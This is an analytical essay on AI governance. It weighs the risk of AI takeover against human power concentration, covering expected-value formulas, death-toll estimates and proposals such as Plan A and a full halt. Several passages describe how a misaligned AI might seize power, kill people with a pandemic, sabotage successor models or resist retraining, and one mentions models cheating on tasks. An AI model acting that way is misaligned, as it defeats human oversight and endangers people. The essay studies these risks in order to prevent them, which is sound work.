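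*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the time pressure on institutions by replaying the last century ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the discussions, later wrote that if they had had only a day to decide, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course. The speedup is equivalent to technology advancing at its normal rate while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

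They give several reasons why some preparation can't wait for aligned superintelligence. Some challenges will arrive before it can help with them. Some opportunities close early, and early decisions set precedents. The appeals court's ruling on Anthropic could become one. If it stands, any supplier that builds limits into its AI risks the same label. Other measures take years to have an effect.

Their most interesting reason is that people bargain more fairly before they know who will win. Today several companies and at least two countries could plausibly lead, so each has some reason to agree to share power afterward. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to agree. METR's findings about Anthropic's speed-up may already be weakening that incentive, although Anthropic was one of the six companies that signed the accord.

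This argument applies more strongly to power grabs than to AI takeover. Everyone who uses AI for alignment research wants its answers to be right. But someone who controls a superintelligence and wants to keep power has no reason to ask it for a better constitution, and people without access to a superintelligence can't ask. Companies and governments should therefore agree on limits before any of them has that kind of advantage, however good later AI turns out to be.

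### Whether AI would speed up institutions too

Institutions will have AI as well. A congressional committee could use it to draft a bill overnight and analyze every objection by morning. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to help institutions a lot, and they want governments to clear away the bureaucracy that makes advanced AI hard to use. But they expect that human thought and fixed procedures will still limit how fast institutions can act.

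How much AI can speed up institutions depends on which steps take the most time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law takes 36 months, 12 for analysis and drafting and 24 for bargaining, votes and notice periods. If AI makes analysis and drafting ten times faster, the law still takes about 25 months, only 30% less. If AI also makes research ten times faster, about 21 years' worth of research at the old pace would happen in that time. Some of the slow steps are also useful. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration took almost a month after the final trial results to hold its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. That notice gives outsiders time to prepare, and a government that abolished it would have fewer people checking its work.

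So far, though, events in 2026 suggest that governments can act quickly when they want to. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and the June order followed within about two months. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the accord came in September, and its first standards are due at the end of January, a little over six months after the break-in. A determined government could probably cope with that delay at the doubled pace METR estimates for Anthropic, but not if AI were making a year's progress every month. These responses also followed events that outsiders could see, and a takeoff inside a company might not produce any.

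A longer timeline would give institutions practice as well as time. Civil servants, judges and reporters who had used AI for ten years would know how it fails and what to ask its makers. They would also have laws and court decisions to work from. This is one of the better reasons to think that both dangers shrink if AI arrives in 2035. But the executive would get the same practice. If ministries use AI heavily while courts and legislatures use it little, ten more years would widen the gap Barak describes.

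Barak proposes giving strong AI to overseers, the press and ordinary citizens. Officials can't hide a crime from an AI auditor among a huge number of documents, and they could let it read more secrets than any human inspector because they can erase its memory afterward. He trusts this approach much more than training AI to refuse to help with a power grab.

It is also one of the few checks on the executive that might be ready by the end of 2027. Congress's auditors could buy access to commercial models within months, though getting the Pentagon to hand over its records would be harder. But the auditors would need models about as good as the ones they were checking, and they wouldn't have them if a company shared its best model only with the president's staff.

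## Which takeover would be worse

If courts, auditors and rival companies all fail to stop a takeover, the outcome depends heavily on who or what ends up in control. The simple rule of putting more effort into the larger danger assumes that an AI takeover and an extreme concentration of power would both leave the future worthless. Anyone who thinks one would be much worse needs a different rule.

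One takeover could be worse than another because it would kill more people alive today, or because the future would contain less good over the very long run. For example, an AI takeover could kill nobody and still be terrible for the long run if the AI then filled the galaxy with something pointless.

### Davidson's case against the human ruler

Months before the main report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leaned towards thinking that an AI takeover would be the less bad of the two. He offered this as a rough note. The argument goes like this:

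1. Current AI models live up to human moral standards better than people do.
2. This follows from their training. Evolution rewarded people for selfishness when they could get away with it, and ordinary life often still does. Developers reward models for seeming kind and helpful, and can watch a model's behavior and even its reasoning more closely than any society can watch its members.
3. People who seize power are worse than average. They are more likely to be self-obsessed and ruthless, and some are vengeful or sadistic, which an AI has less reason to be.
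4. So a person who took over the world would probably use it worse than an AI would.

But an AI that seizes power isn't a typical AI either. Davidson accepts this and thinks it makes AI takeover look worse, because a takeover suggests that training went badly wrong. He doubts, though, that training would have gone wrong in every way. Whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects the law and accepts human control, and only partly on its long-run goals. Developers could fail to make an AI accept control and still succeed in making it care about people.

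How much this helps depends on how much more likely AIs with bad values are to seize power. If 80% of possible AIs have good values and the bad ones are four times as likely to seize power, then learning that an AI has taken over lowers the chance that its values are good from 80% to 50%. If the bad ones are 20 times as likely, the chance falls to about 17%. Davidson's conclusion depends on the ratio being closer to four than to 20.

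He also thinks a human ruler is more likely to make enormous blunders, for example by mishandling threats from a rival, though a ruler who took an AI's advice could avoid most of them. And someone who was cruel while seeking power might behave better after gaining it, with nobody left to fear and more wealth than anyone could use.

Davidson's biggest caveat is that future training may give AI worse values. Developers are running out of internet text, so he expected them to train models more and more on automated tasks that a computer can score, such as games, programming and AI research. Such training rewards wanting to make progress every minute, avoiding anything the task doesn't strictly need, and perhaps disliking clocks that show the work is late. An AI with those drives might use the future for something almost worthless to people. Davidson still expected some training in kindness to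 remain, and the future to hold a large amount of value as a result.

The caveat is more worrying now that reinforcement learning seems to account for more of what models can do. As a remedy, Davidson suggested that developers could train a programming model inside a simulated company, with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grade how it treated them.

### The case for the human ruler

Some readers of the note thought its arguments supported the opposite conclusion. One objected that reinforcement learning often produces goals the trainers never wanted. In a well-known example, a model meant to spot tumors learned to spot the rulers in the pictures instead. Davidson expects an AI's goals to be recognizable and broadly good, because people and AIs divide the world into similar concepts. The failures seen so far give this view some support. Hutchinson (2026) observes in *Why are longtermists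 so much less focused on human extinction these days?* that a model that cheats to finish a task has a goal anyone can understand. But an AI could understand human concepts without caring about people.

A human ruler would also probably want other people around. Beyond food and safety, most of what people want involves others, such as love, admiration, obedience and even fear. Hutchinson similarly argues that human goals tend to make other people's survival useful, whereas an AI might have a use for the atoms they're made of. One reply was that a dictator could get all this from AI companions built to be funnier and more admiring than any person. Past conquerors kept people alive partly because they needed soldiers and farmers, so their record is weak evidence about a ruler who needs neither. That seems right, but no longer needing people's work is a weak reason to kill everybody.

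The hope that a dictatorship would end is less well founded. Dictators have often lost power by dying, and their successors may be better. Hutchinson warns that advanced AI could make a ruler immortal, perhaps by copying the ruler's mind onto a computer, and even if the ruler died, AI could enforce their wishes. But new technology has often upset the balance of power, and there would be a lot of it, so a dictatorship might still fall, whereas humanity could not recover from extinction.

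### How many people an AI takeover would kill

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if AI systems took over, the expected death toll would be about half of the people alive, and the chance of human extinction would be around 25%. He counts it as death if an AI rewires someone's mind without consent so thoroughly that they become a different person.

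Most of the deaths come from two causes. The first is industry, because an AI with complete power could cover the Earth in factories, boil the oceans and kill everyone as a side effect. But keeping people alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a very slight wish to do so might be enough. The AI might have that wish itself, or expect aliens it later met to reward it for sparing people. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that the wish exists and roughly an 80% chance that it would then be enough, which gives about a 70% chance that it keeps people alive. It might fail if several AIs were racing one another, or if the AI was too impatient to wait a month. After some further adjustments, he puts the chance of extinction through industry at 15%.

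The second cause of death is the takeover itself, because an AI might release a pandemic to improve its odds. Greenblatt thinks this would kill about a quarter of people in expectation if industry hadn't already killed everyone. He adds a small chance that the AI would want to kill people. On these estimates, everyone dies in 25 of 100 takeovers and an average of 35% of people die in the other 75, so a takeover kills about half of all people in expectation (25% + 26%).

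These estimates come from multiplying guesses together, and other people guess very differently. One reader put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15%, arguing that developers who had taught it real concern for people wouldn't have lost control of it. William MacAskill, replying to Hutchinson, put the chance that humanity survives a takeover past 2100 at more than 50%, and perhaps 80% or more.

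Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects AI to kill either few people or nearly everyone. People would fight back if the oceans started to boil, and an AI that beat them would have a reason to kill the survivors. Hospitals and power grids also keep deaths down until they fail, and then deaths can soar. Levin estimates that AI has a 29% chance of killing everyone or leaving only a tiny, powerless remnant, an 8% chance of killing between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance of killing fewer than 1%. Given a takeover, Levin expects 89% of people to die. That is much higher than Greenblatt's figure, but Levin seems to count only the first two outcomes as takeovers (29 plus about 4, divided by 37, is 89%), which leaves out any takeover that kills fewer than 1% of people.

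Deaths are an enormous part of what makes an AI takeover bad for people alive now, but they matter less to someone who mainly cares about the long run. In a discussion under Barnett's *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023), Greenblatt wrote that, on the long-run view, a takeover with extinction is not much worse than a complete takeover without it. He thought AIs that took over would achieve perhaps 10 to 30% of the value the future would have under human control.

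### Whether the arrival date changes the severity

Barnett is one of the few people to have put separate numbers on early and late AI. Barnett set the value of aligned AI at 100% if it was built immediately and 50% if it was built in 100 years. Unaligned AI got 15% if it was built immediately and 25% if it was built in 100 years. So misalignment would destroy 85% of the value aligned AI would achieve if built immediately, and half of what it would achieve if built in 100 years. Much of the change comes from the fall in the value of aligned AI, so this isn't a forecast that later AI would be nicer. Barnett cares a lot about the people, communities and values that exist today, and expects most of them to be gone in a century. Barnett hadn't thought much about the exact figures.

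A better reason to think an early AI takeover would be less bad is that current models, in Forethought's view, get a head start from human writing. An AI that seized power in 2027 would probably have had that head start, so it might care about some of the same things as people, while one that seized power in 2045 might not. But in a fast takeoff, the system that takes control could be many generations removed from anything people trained, so the number of generations could matter more than the year.

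A slower takeoff might make an AI takeover deadlier. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill more people, because they'd find it harder to be sure of winning without doing so, and failed attempts could kill many people too. If longer timelines bring slower takeoffs, weaker systems will have more time to attempt a takeover. This would affect the number of deaths much more than the long-run value of the future.

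The likely human ruler also changes on Taylor's figures, from an American coup leader in 2027 to a Chinese leader in 2045. Davidson's point about selection fits the American coup better, because someone who overthrows a democracy has shown a willingness to break its most important rules, while a Chinese leader might dominate the world without staging a coup. That leader would still have risen through a system without competitive elections, and MacAskill thinks people with good enough values are much less likely to hold power if China dominates than if the United States does. It isn't clear which of these rulers would be worse.

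### How severity changes the balance

To include severity, the earlier formula for the value of the future needs two more terms:

(1 − p) × [(1 − c) × r + c × h] + p × a

As before, p is the chance of an AI takeover, c is the chance of extreme power concentration if there isn't one, and r is the value of a future that avoids both. The new terms are h, the value left after a human takeover, and a, the value left after an AI takeover. Lowering p by one percentage point adds 0.01 × [(1 − c) × r + c × h − a]. Lowering c by a point adds 0.01 × (1 − p) × (r − h). The first gain is larger if:

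(p − c) × (r − h) > a − h

If the two takeovers are equally bad, the right side is zero and the larger danger deserves more effort, as before. If they aren't, the answer can change. The table uses the 2027 figures from earlier, with an assumed p of 35%. Taylor's estimates give a c of 24% and an r of 0.28.

| Assumption for 2027 | h | a | Gain from a point off p | Gain from a point off c | Better target |
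|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both takeovers destroy everything | 0 | 0 | 0.21% | 0.18% | AI takeover |
| The AI preserves some value | 0 | 0.05 | 0.16% | 0.18% | Human power grab |
| The AI preserves some value, a human ruler half | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.20% | 0.09% | AI takeover |

The second row keeps the probabilities of both dangers the same. An AI takeover is still much more likely, but a human power grab becomes the better target because it leaves a future worth nothing, while an AI takeover leaves one worth 0.05. The better target changes once a passes about 0.031. That is roughly 14% of the value Taylor's figures give to a future without an AI takeover (0.76 × 0.28 = 0.21), which is within Greenblatt's range of 10 to 30%. Even if the AI's future were worthless, a human power grab could be the better target if a sadistic ruler made the future worse than nothing. With h at −0.05, lowering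 c by a point is again worth slightly more.

The third row reverses the result. If a dictatorship would keep half the value of a good future, reducing the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point does about twice as much good as reducing the risk of a human power grab by one point, even though a future under AI would still have some value.

The same thing can happen when AI arrives late. With p at 10%, c at 25% and r at 0.21 for 2045, power concentration is the better target if both takeovers destroy everything. But AI takeover becomes the better target if it would leave nothing and a human ruler would preserve more than about 13% of a good future's value. Anyone who confidently ranks the two dangers by arrival date is therefore assuming that the two takeovers would be about equally bad, or that the worse one is also more likely.

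One respondent to Davidson's note pointed out that a project that only slightly improves alignment matters most in worlds where developers nearly succeed. An AI that barely escaped control in such a world would probably keep more human values than the average AI that took over. The relevant value of a would then be higher, which slightly strengthens the case for working on power grabs.

People could also try to make a takeover less bad if it happens. On the 2027 figures, raising a by 0.01 adds 0.35% of the best achievable future, more than cutting either risk by one percentage point would. Raising h by 0.01 adds only 0.16%. On the 2045 figures, raising h adds more, about 0.23% compared with 0.1% for a. Nobody knows how hard it would be to raise either value. Davidson's simulated company is an attempt to raise a, and Greenblatt told Barnett it was plausible that giving AIs more sensible values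 would do more good than preventing a takeover.

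## Slowing down, and measures that lower one danger but raise the other

Governments could change when advanced AI arrives. In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development (Transformer, *The best AI bill yet may not get far*). In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*). The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow frontier AI development deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools (Fortune, 2026).

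A slowdown would give safety researchers and legislators more time. But somebody has to enforce it, and a government that can stop every AI company has a lot of power over everyone who depends on AI.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project released on 9 July (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In its scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes this as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Kokotajlo's team gives something like it a 5 to 20% chance, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

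The plan has four parts, and the team expects each to help against both dangers:

1. The two governments ban the rapid self-improvement that could follow once AI systems do AI research. Researchers get time to check each generation of AI before the next one arrives, and no company can get years ahead of its rivals within months.
2. Developers publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centers, while customers' conversations stay private. Outside scientists can spot unsafe methods, and a company chief would find it much harder to plant a hidden loyalty.
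3. Many companies in several countries catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a law and security site, that several companies in one country aren't enough, because the government could nationalize them all and leave one person in control. Developers can also use AI from rival companies to monitor each new model for signs of misalignment.
4. Each government can destroy the data centers the other has built since the deal began. If the deal breaks down, neither side can then use the chips it built up during the truce to race towards superintelligence.

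In principle, neither government has to trust the other. Scott Alexander, who helped write parts of the plan, explains how they could check each other's compliance in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, and all are in the United States, China or countries under their influence, so the two governments could audit the factories together. The team thinks the governments could trace about 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centers that both countries inspect. Data centers that only serve customers would have slow connections between their chips, which makes training very inefficient. The monitoring equipment needs another year or two of development. 80,000 Hours reports that it would then add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a new data center.

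Under Plan A, the two countries pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts. They put vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment under heavy monitoring, and the pause can last as long as the work takes. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade, but that a billion trustworthy AIs thinking at 100 times human speed might do it in a few years. He still puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15%.

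Plan A does less to stop people gradually losing influence. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have paid work, and a government dividend supports the rest. This resembles the situation Kulveit and colleagues warn about, in which rulers no longer need their citizens' work. Kokotajlo's team relies on competition and openness to keep the rulers in check.

Alexander also explains why the plan doesn't delay superintelligence for 50 years. Arms treaties tend to break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. The hidden 1.5% of chips would eventually be enough to build a dangerous AI, though the team calculates that this would take more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also let more people train dangerous AI on modest hardware. So the two governments probably have a decade or two to get what they want from the deal.

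### What happens if the deal collapses

Davidson's main objection to Plan A, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, is that it slows software progress while countries keep building chips. He estimates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, the race to superintelligence would be much faster than if nobody had signed it.

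The size of the speedup is uncertain. Davidson's calculation assumes that ten times the computing power makes self-improvement about five times as fast, but Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a figure of about three. The table assumes that in 2030 it would have taken a year to get from automated AI research to superintelligence.

| Year the deal collapses | Time to superintelligence, at five times per tenfold | At three times per tenfold |
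|---|---|---|
| 2033 | About 2 weeks | About 6 weeks |
| 2040 | About 14 hours | 4 to 5 days |

Even at Kokotajlo's figure, people would have almost no time to react. How much this counts against Plan A depends on how dangerous the race would have been anyway. Davidson points out that if the default path were 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly make it worse. If the default risk were 10%, and a shortage of chips would have kept progress slow, a collapsed deal could turn a fairly safe world into a very dangerous one.

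When Lawfare's host raised Davidson's point, Kokotajlo agreed that it was a problem and said the plan's kill switches are a fail-safe. The team calls the arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction". American data centers would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could easily seize or destroy them. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the other country.

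Davidson doubts that anybody would use the switch. China would not destroy the data centers of a cheating United States because it would lose its own, just as nuclear powers hold their fire because the other side would fire back. China would also go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having about a tenth as much. To prevent quick rebuilding, it would also have to destroy the chip factories and the robots that build them, which by then would be most of the physical economy.

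Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could decide, without human approval, whether to destroy most of the economy. This would make the threat more believable, but it would give AI that power before people had finished working out how to trust it.

Davidson leans towards freezing chip production instead and letting software improve slowly. This would leave much less spare computing power to fuel a race. The drawbacks are that software is easier to steal, and that large models which write out their reasoning are probably easier to align than small, efficient ones that don't. But governments could start this way and allow more chips later, whereas they would find it very hard to scrap data centers they had already built. Davidson still thinks the basic logic of Plan A is sound.

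### Whether the enforcers would take the power

Other critics worry about what the governments could do while the deal was working. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't, so the American president and Xi Jinping threaten and yell at each other until Xi gives in. According to the essay, neither country would probably put its economy at the other's mercy on those terms. China may not see a need for a deal, since it is only about eight months behind in AI and leads in robots, batteries and electricity.

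The critic is also alarmed by the surveillance the plan makes possible. Governments would have physical access to the data centers that run nearly all AI, and would ban new advanced open-weight models that people could run elsewhere. The plan guarantees that companies won't keep users' conversations, but only for computing power up to a worldwide cap equivalent to 100,000 H100s (a common AI chip). The cap for computing power without that guarantee is 100 billion, a million times as much.

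One of the plan's writers replied that surveillance would be worse without a deal, because fewer companies would control AI and the public would see less of what they did. The writer added that Plan A would still work fairly well without the open-weights ban and with much more private use. A commenter countered that any plan of this kind has a close variant in which the people enforcing it also keep the power. For example, the two governments could agree to everything in Plan A except the privacy rules. The writer answered that several governments, some of them democracies, would be far less bad than a single dictator.

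A government might not wait for a deal. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement noted that a president who accepted its picture of superintelligence could take over the AI companies, and would have strong political reasons to do so. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* concedes that the plan would give governments a larger role in AI than they have now, and calls this "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects them to use that role badly.

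The earlier rule for comparing the dangers shows how big that downside would have to be to outweigh the benefit of slowing down. Suppose a race carries a 50% risk of AI takeover and, if AI doesn't take over, a 24% risk of extreme power concentration. The chance of avoiding both is 0.5 × 0.76 = 38%. A slowdown that cut the takeover risk to 20% would be worth it unless it raised the risk of power concentration above about 52%. But someone who thinks a slowdown would only cut the takeover risk from 10% to 5% should reject it if it raised the risk of power concentration from 24% to more than 28%. People who disagree about Plan A may therefore agree about the danger from governments and disagree about the danger from misaligned AI.

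### Slowing American companies first

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he partly regretted leaving serious American regulation out of the scenario until after the deal. He now thinks China is more likely to agree if the United States has already started. In August, in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, his team set out four tools:

1. **A temporary pause.** Companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which leaves none for training.
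2. **Fixed shares.** Companies use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, and publish the safety work. At most 5% is left for making AI more capable.
3. **Older models for research.** Companies may do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. **A cap on risk.** Independent assessors with an employee's level of access estimate the chance that each company will cause an existential catastrophe, and the government sets a limit.

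Under the publication rule, regulators don't have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used the 25% to make its AI more capable would pay the whole cost and have to share the results with its competitors.

The nine-month rule probably does the most against both dangers. The public would get each model before the company could use it for AI research, and a misaligned model would have to wait before it could sabotage the next one. The rule would be a small burden if progress stayed slow and a larger one if it sped up. It wouldn't stop an executive from using an unreleased model for hacking or political strategy.

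The team thinks the cap on risk would be best if governments ran it well. In its example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of AI takeover. The cap reduces this to about 40% by allowing each of three leading companies about a 1% risk per month, which adds up to a combined risk of about 42% over 18 months. But if the slowdown extended the takeoff to 30 months, the same monthly cap would allow a combined risk of about 60%, so a longer takeoff needs a lower monthly cap.

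The cap is also the easiest tool for a government to abuse, because it depends on risk estimates. These are a matter of judgment, and nobody can prove that an assessor was biased. Anthropic, for example, might get a bad score because of its dispute with the Pentagon. A president can't easily use fixed shares to punish one company, since they apply equally to all. The cap is the best tool against misaligned AI, but it could be the worst for preventing a power grab unless the government has no say in choosing the assessors.

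The team estimates that China is four to eight months behind American companies but would take about a year to catch up if they stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. A slowdown by the US alone would therefore gain about a year, while an international one could gain decades.

Everyone on the team thinks the government should be slowing companies aggressively by the time AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone. In August their median dates for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030, and they disagreed about whether the government should start immediately. The AI Futures Project's November forecast puts a harder milestone in 2027, so by the team's own rule the government should start now or very soon.

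### A full halt

Some people think Plan A goes much too fast. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose stopping before AI can automate AI research, possibly for decades. The institute is a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

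Their agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 calculations. Officials would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Because better algorithms would let people do more with less computing power, governments would also ban some AI research. People could keep using existing AI.

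Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think the risk is lower than on the current path. That is plausible, because nobody can use a superintelligence to stage a coup if none has been built. But intelligence agencies would hunt for chips, inspectors would watch laboratories and governments would police research, perhaps for decades. The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council.

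The AI Futures Project takes the idea of a halt seriously and says it might even be better than Plan A. One reader of its announcement wanted to go further and stop researchers from sharing discoveries, since openness could help somebody learn to build superintelligence on modest hardware. A commenter replied that officials from both countries would then know about such a method but the public wouldn't, and either government could use it in secret. Secrecy might slow the discovery of dangerous methods, but it would give two governments control of any that were found.

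### Whether to race instead

Kokotajlo's team compares Plan A and a full halt with three options that don't need China's agreement. American companies could race at full speed, slow down by a few months while staying ahead, or slow down by that much while the government also slows China against its will. The last option could mean strict export controls or, at the extreme, sabotage and military strikes. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Kokotajlo cut his estimate for the full-speed race from 30% to 20%.

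The strongest reason to race is the concern that an authoritarian rival would use AI to gain or entrench power. Anthropic describes the Chinese Communist Party as the regime best able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule, and credits American innovation and export controls for the US lead. Davidson shares some of this concern. Plan A would let China nearly catch up, and he thinks a decisive Chinese advantage would probably lead to a single global dictator. He still thinks the plan reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship.

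For 2027, Taylor gives extreme power concentration a 50% chance if China dominates and 22% if the United States does. If racing moved ten percentage points of probability from Chinese to American dominance, it would lower the risk of extreme power concentration by about 3 points (0.1 × 28). In the AI Futures Project's example, a careful slowdown lowers the risk of AI takeover by 35 points. Racing could still be the better choice for someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved, but the risk of Chinese dominance alone doesn't justify it.

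Kokotajlo thinks even a successful race would give power to a tiny group, and that China and Russia might go to war to prevent this. The researcher Richard Ngo objects to calling it a race at all, because nobody wins if the AI escapes control. Racing also may not keep China behind. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies, so China could have the same systems soon after they do. A company that slowed down and improved its security might end up with a larger lead.

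### Measures that pull the two dangers apart

Merging Western AI development into one project is the most drastic way governments and companies could lower one danger at the expense of the other. The companies would no longer race one another, and the project could stop for safety checks without losing customers to a rival. But one group would control the best AI, which would make a power grab easier.

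Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with a lot of uncertainty, that merging Western AGI projects into one would probably do more harm than good. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose a hidden loyalty in the project's AI, and the project would have less reason to sell its best AI to the public. Written rules could require outside access, but the project might ignore them once it had enough power. Forethought also doubts that a merger would make AI much safer, because China would probably speed up and try harder to steal the models. Governments could use ordinary regulation to limit racing between companies without merging them. A merger is most tempting on a short timeline, when the government would have the least time to design checks on it.

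Restricting access to strong models also concentrates power. Restrictions keep hacking tools from criminals and give defenders time to fix their systems, but they do little against misaligned AI inside the company that built it, because that company keeps full access. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns that a company which controls access to the frontier can start to see itself as the technology's governor. A restriction that lasts a few weeks while people patch software is much easier to justify than one with no end date.

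Open weights have the opposite effect. People can run the models privately, so a would-be dictator faces opponents with strong AI of their own. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a pause becomes much harder to enforce. Terrorists can use the models too, and one of Plan A's writers expects that unrestricted open models would eventually help them engineer pandemics, though better defenses might prevent the worst.

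Open models protect against a power grab only if they are nearly as good as the best private ones. A lag of a few months behind private models matters much more in a fast takeoff, so open models protect better in a slow one, which probably goes with a longer timeline.

Training AI to refuse illegitimate orders, such as orders to help with a coup, makes a power grab harder. It doesn't make misalignment more dangerous if the model still lets its developers shut it down or retrain it. A model that also resisted retraining would stop more plotters, but it would raise the danger from misaligned AI.

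Plan A ends with an extreme version of this idea. Around 2040, once people are sure they have solved alignment, the two governments give AI control over nuclear weapons and similar powers. Elected leaders and officials still make ordinary policy, but an AI would refuse a coup leader who ordered a launch. Doing that in 2027 would mean relying entirely on alignment methods that still fail in ordinary use.

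### Measures that lower both dangers

A coup plotter and a misaligned AI could exploit many of the same weaknesses. Both benefit if testers miss a model's hidden goals, if the next model's training is open to tampering or if nobody monitors how AI is used. Better tests for hidden goals, stronger model security and monitoring of how insiders use the models therefore help against both. A plotter would probably also make misalignment worse, by teaching an AI to deceive auditors or rushing it into military use.

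Openness about models and computing power also lowers both risks, although publishing every algorithm would strengthen China and anyone hiding chips. A company could instead give the same information to outside auditors in confidence, but this would help less because fewer people could check its work. Clear rules for AI in ministries and armies could specify who may give an order, which orders an AI must refuse and who sees the logs. This would make it harder for a misaligned AI or an ambitious official to claim that an unusual action was allowed.

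The table gives rough judgments of each measure's effect on the two dangers.

| Measure | AI takeover | Human power grab | How much the date matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for hidden goals, model security, monitoring of insiders | Lower | Lower | Worth doing on every timeline |
| Clear rules for AI in government | Lower | Lower | Worth doing on every timeline, ideally before armies have many robots |
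| Openness to auditors or the public | Lower | Lower, but full publication helps China | Auditors on every timeline, full publication mainly as part of a deal |
| Refusing illegitimate orders while accepting correction | Little change | Lower | Worth doing on every timeline |
| Fixed shares and older models for research | Lower | Slightly lower | Needed from about the time AI automates coding |
| Cap on assessed risk | Lower if assessors are good | Could be higher | Better with years to build independent assessors |
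| US–China deal or full halt | Lower unless the deal collapses | Uncertain | Needs verification equipment before automated research |
| One Western project | Perhaps lower | Higher | Most tempting on short timelines |
| Long-term restricted access | Little change | Higher | Worst in a fast takeoff |
| Open weights | Higher | Lower if nearly as good as the best models | More useful in a slow takeoff |

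Fist and colleagues want governments to start with measures they won't regret if forecasts turn out wrong. Two of the five tests they list in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* are especially good fits for measures that lower both dangers. A measure should be cheap or clearly useful even if automated AI research proves unlikely, and it shouldn't create a regulator that somebody could easily misuse. The other three tests require a measure to target only AI development that risks serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and avoid putting cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage.

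The group recommends, among other things, that the United States use its existing talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Even people who oppose a slowdown today have reason to support this. The verification equipment needs a year or two of work, so a president who decided on a deal only after AI had automated research would probably have nothing to enforce it with.
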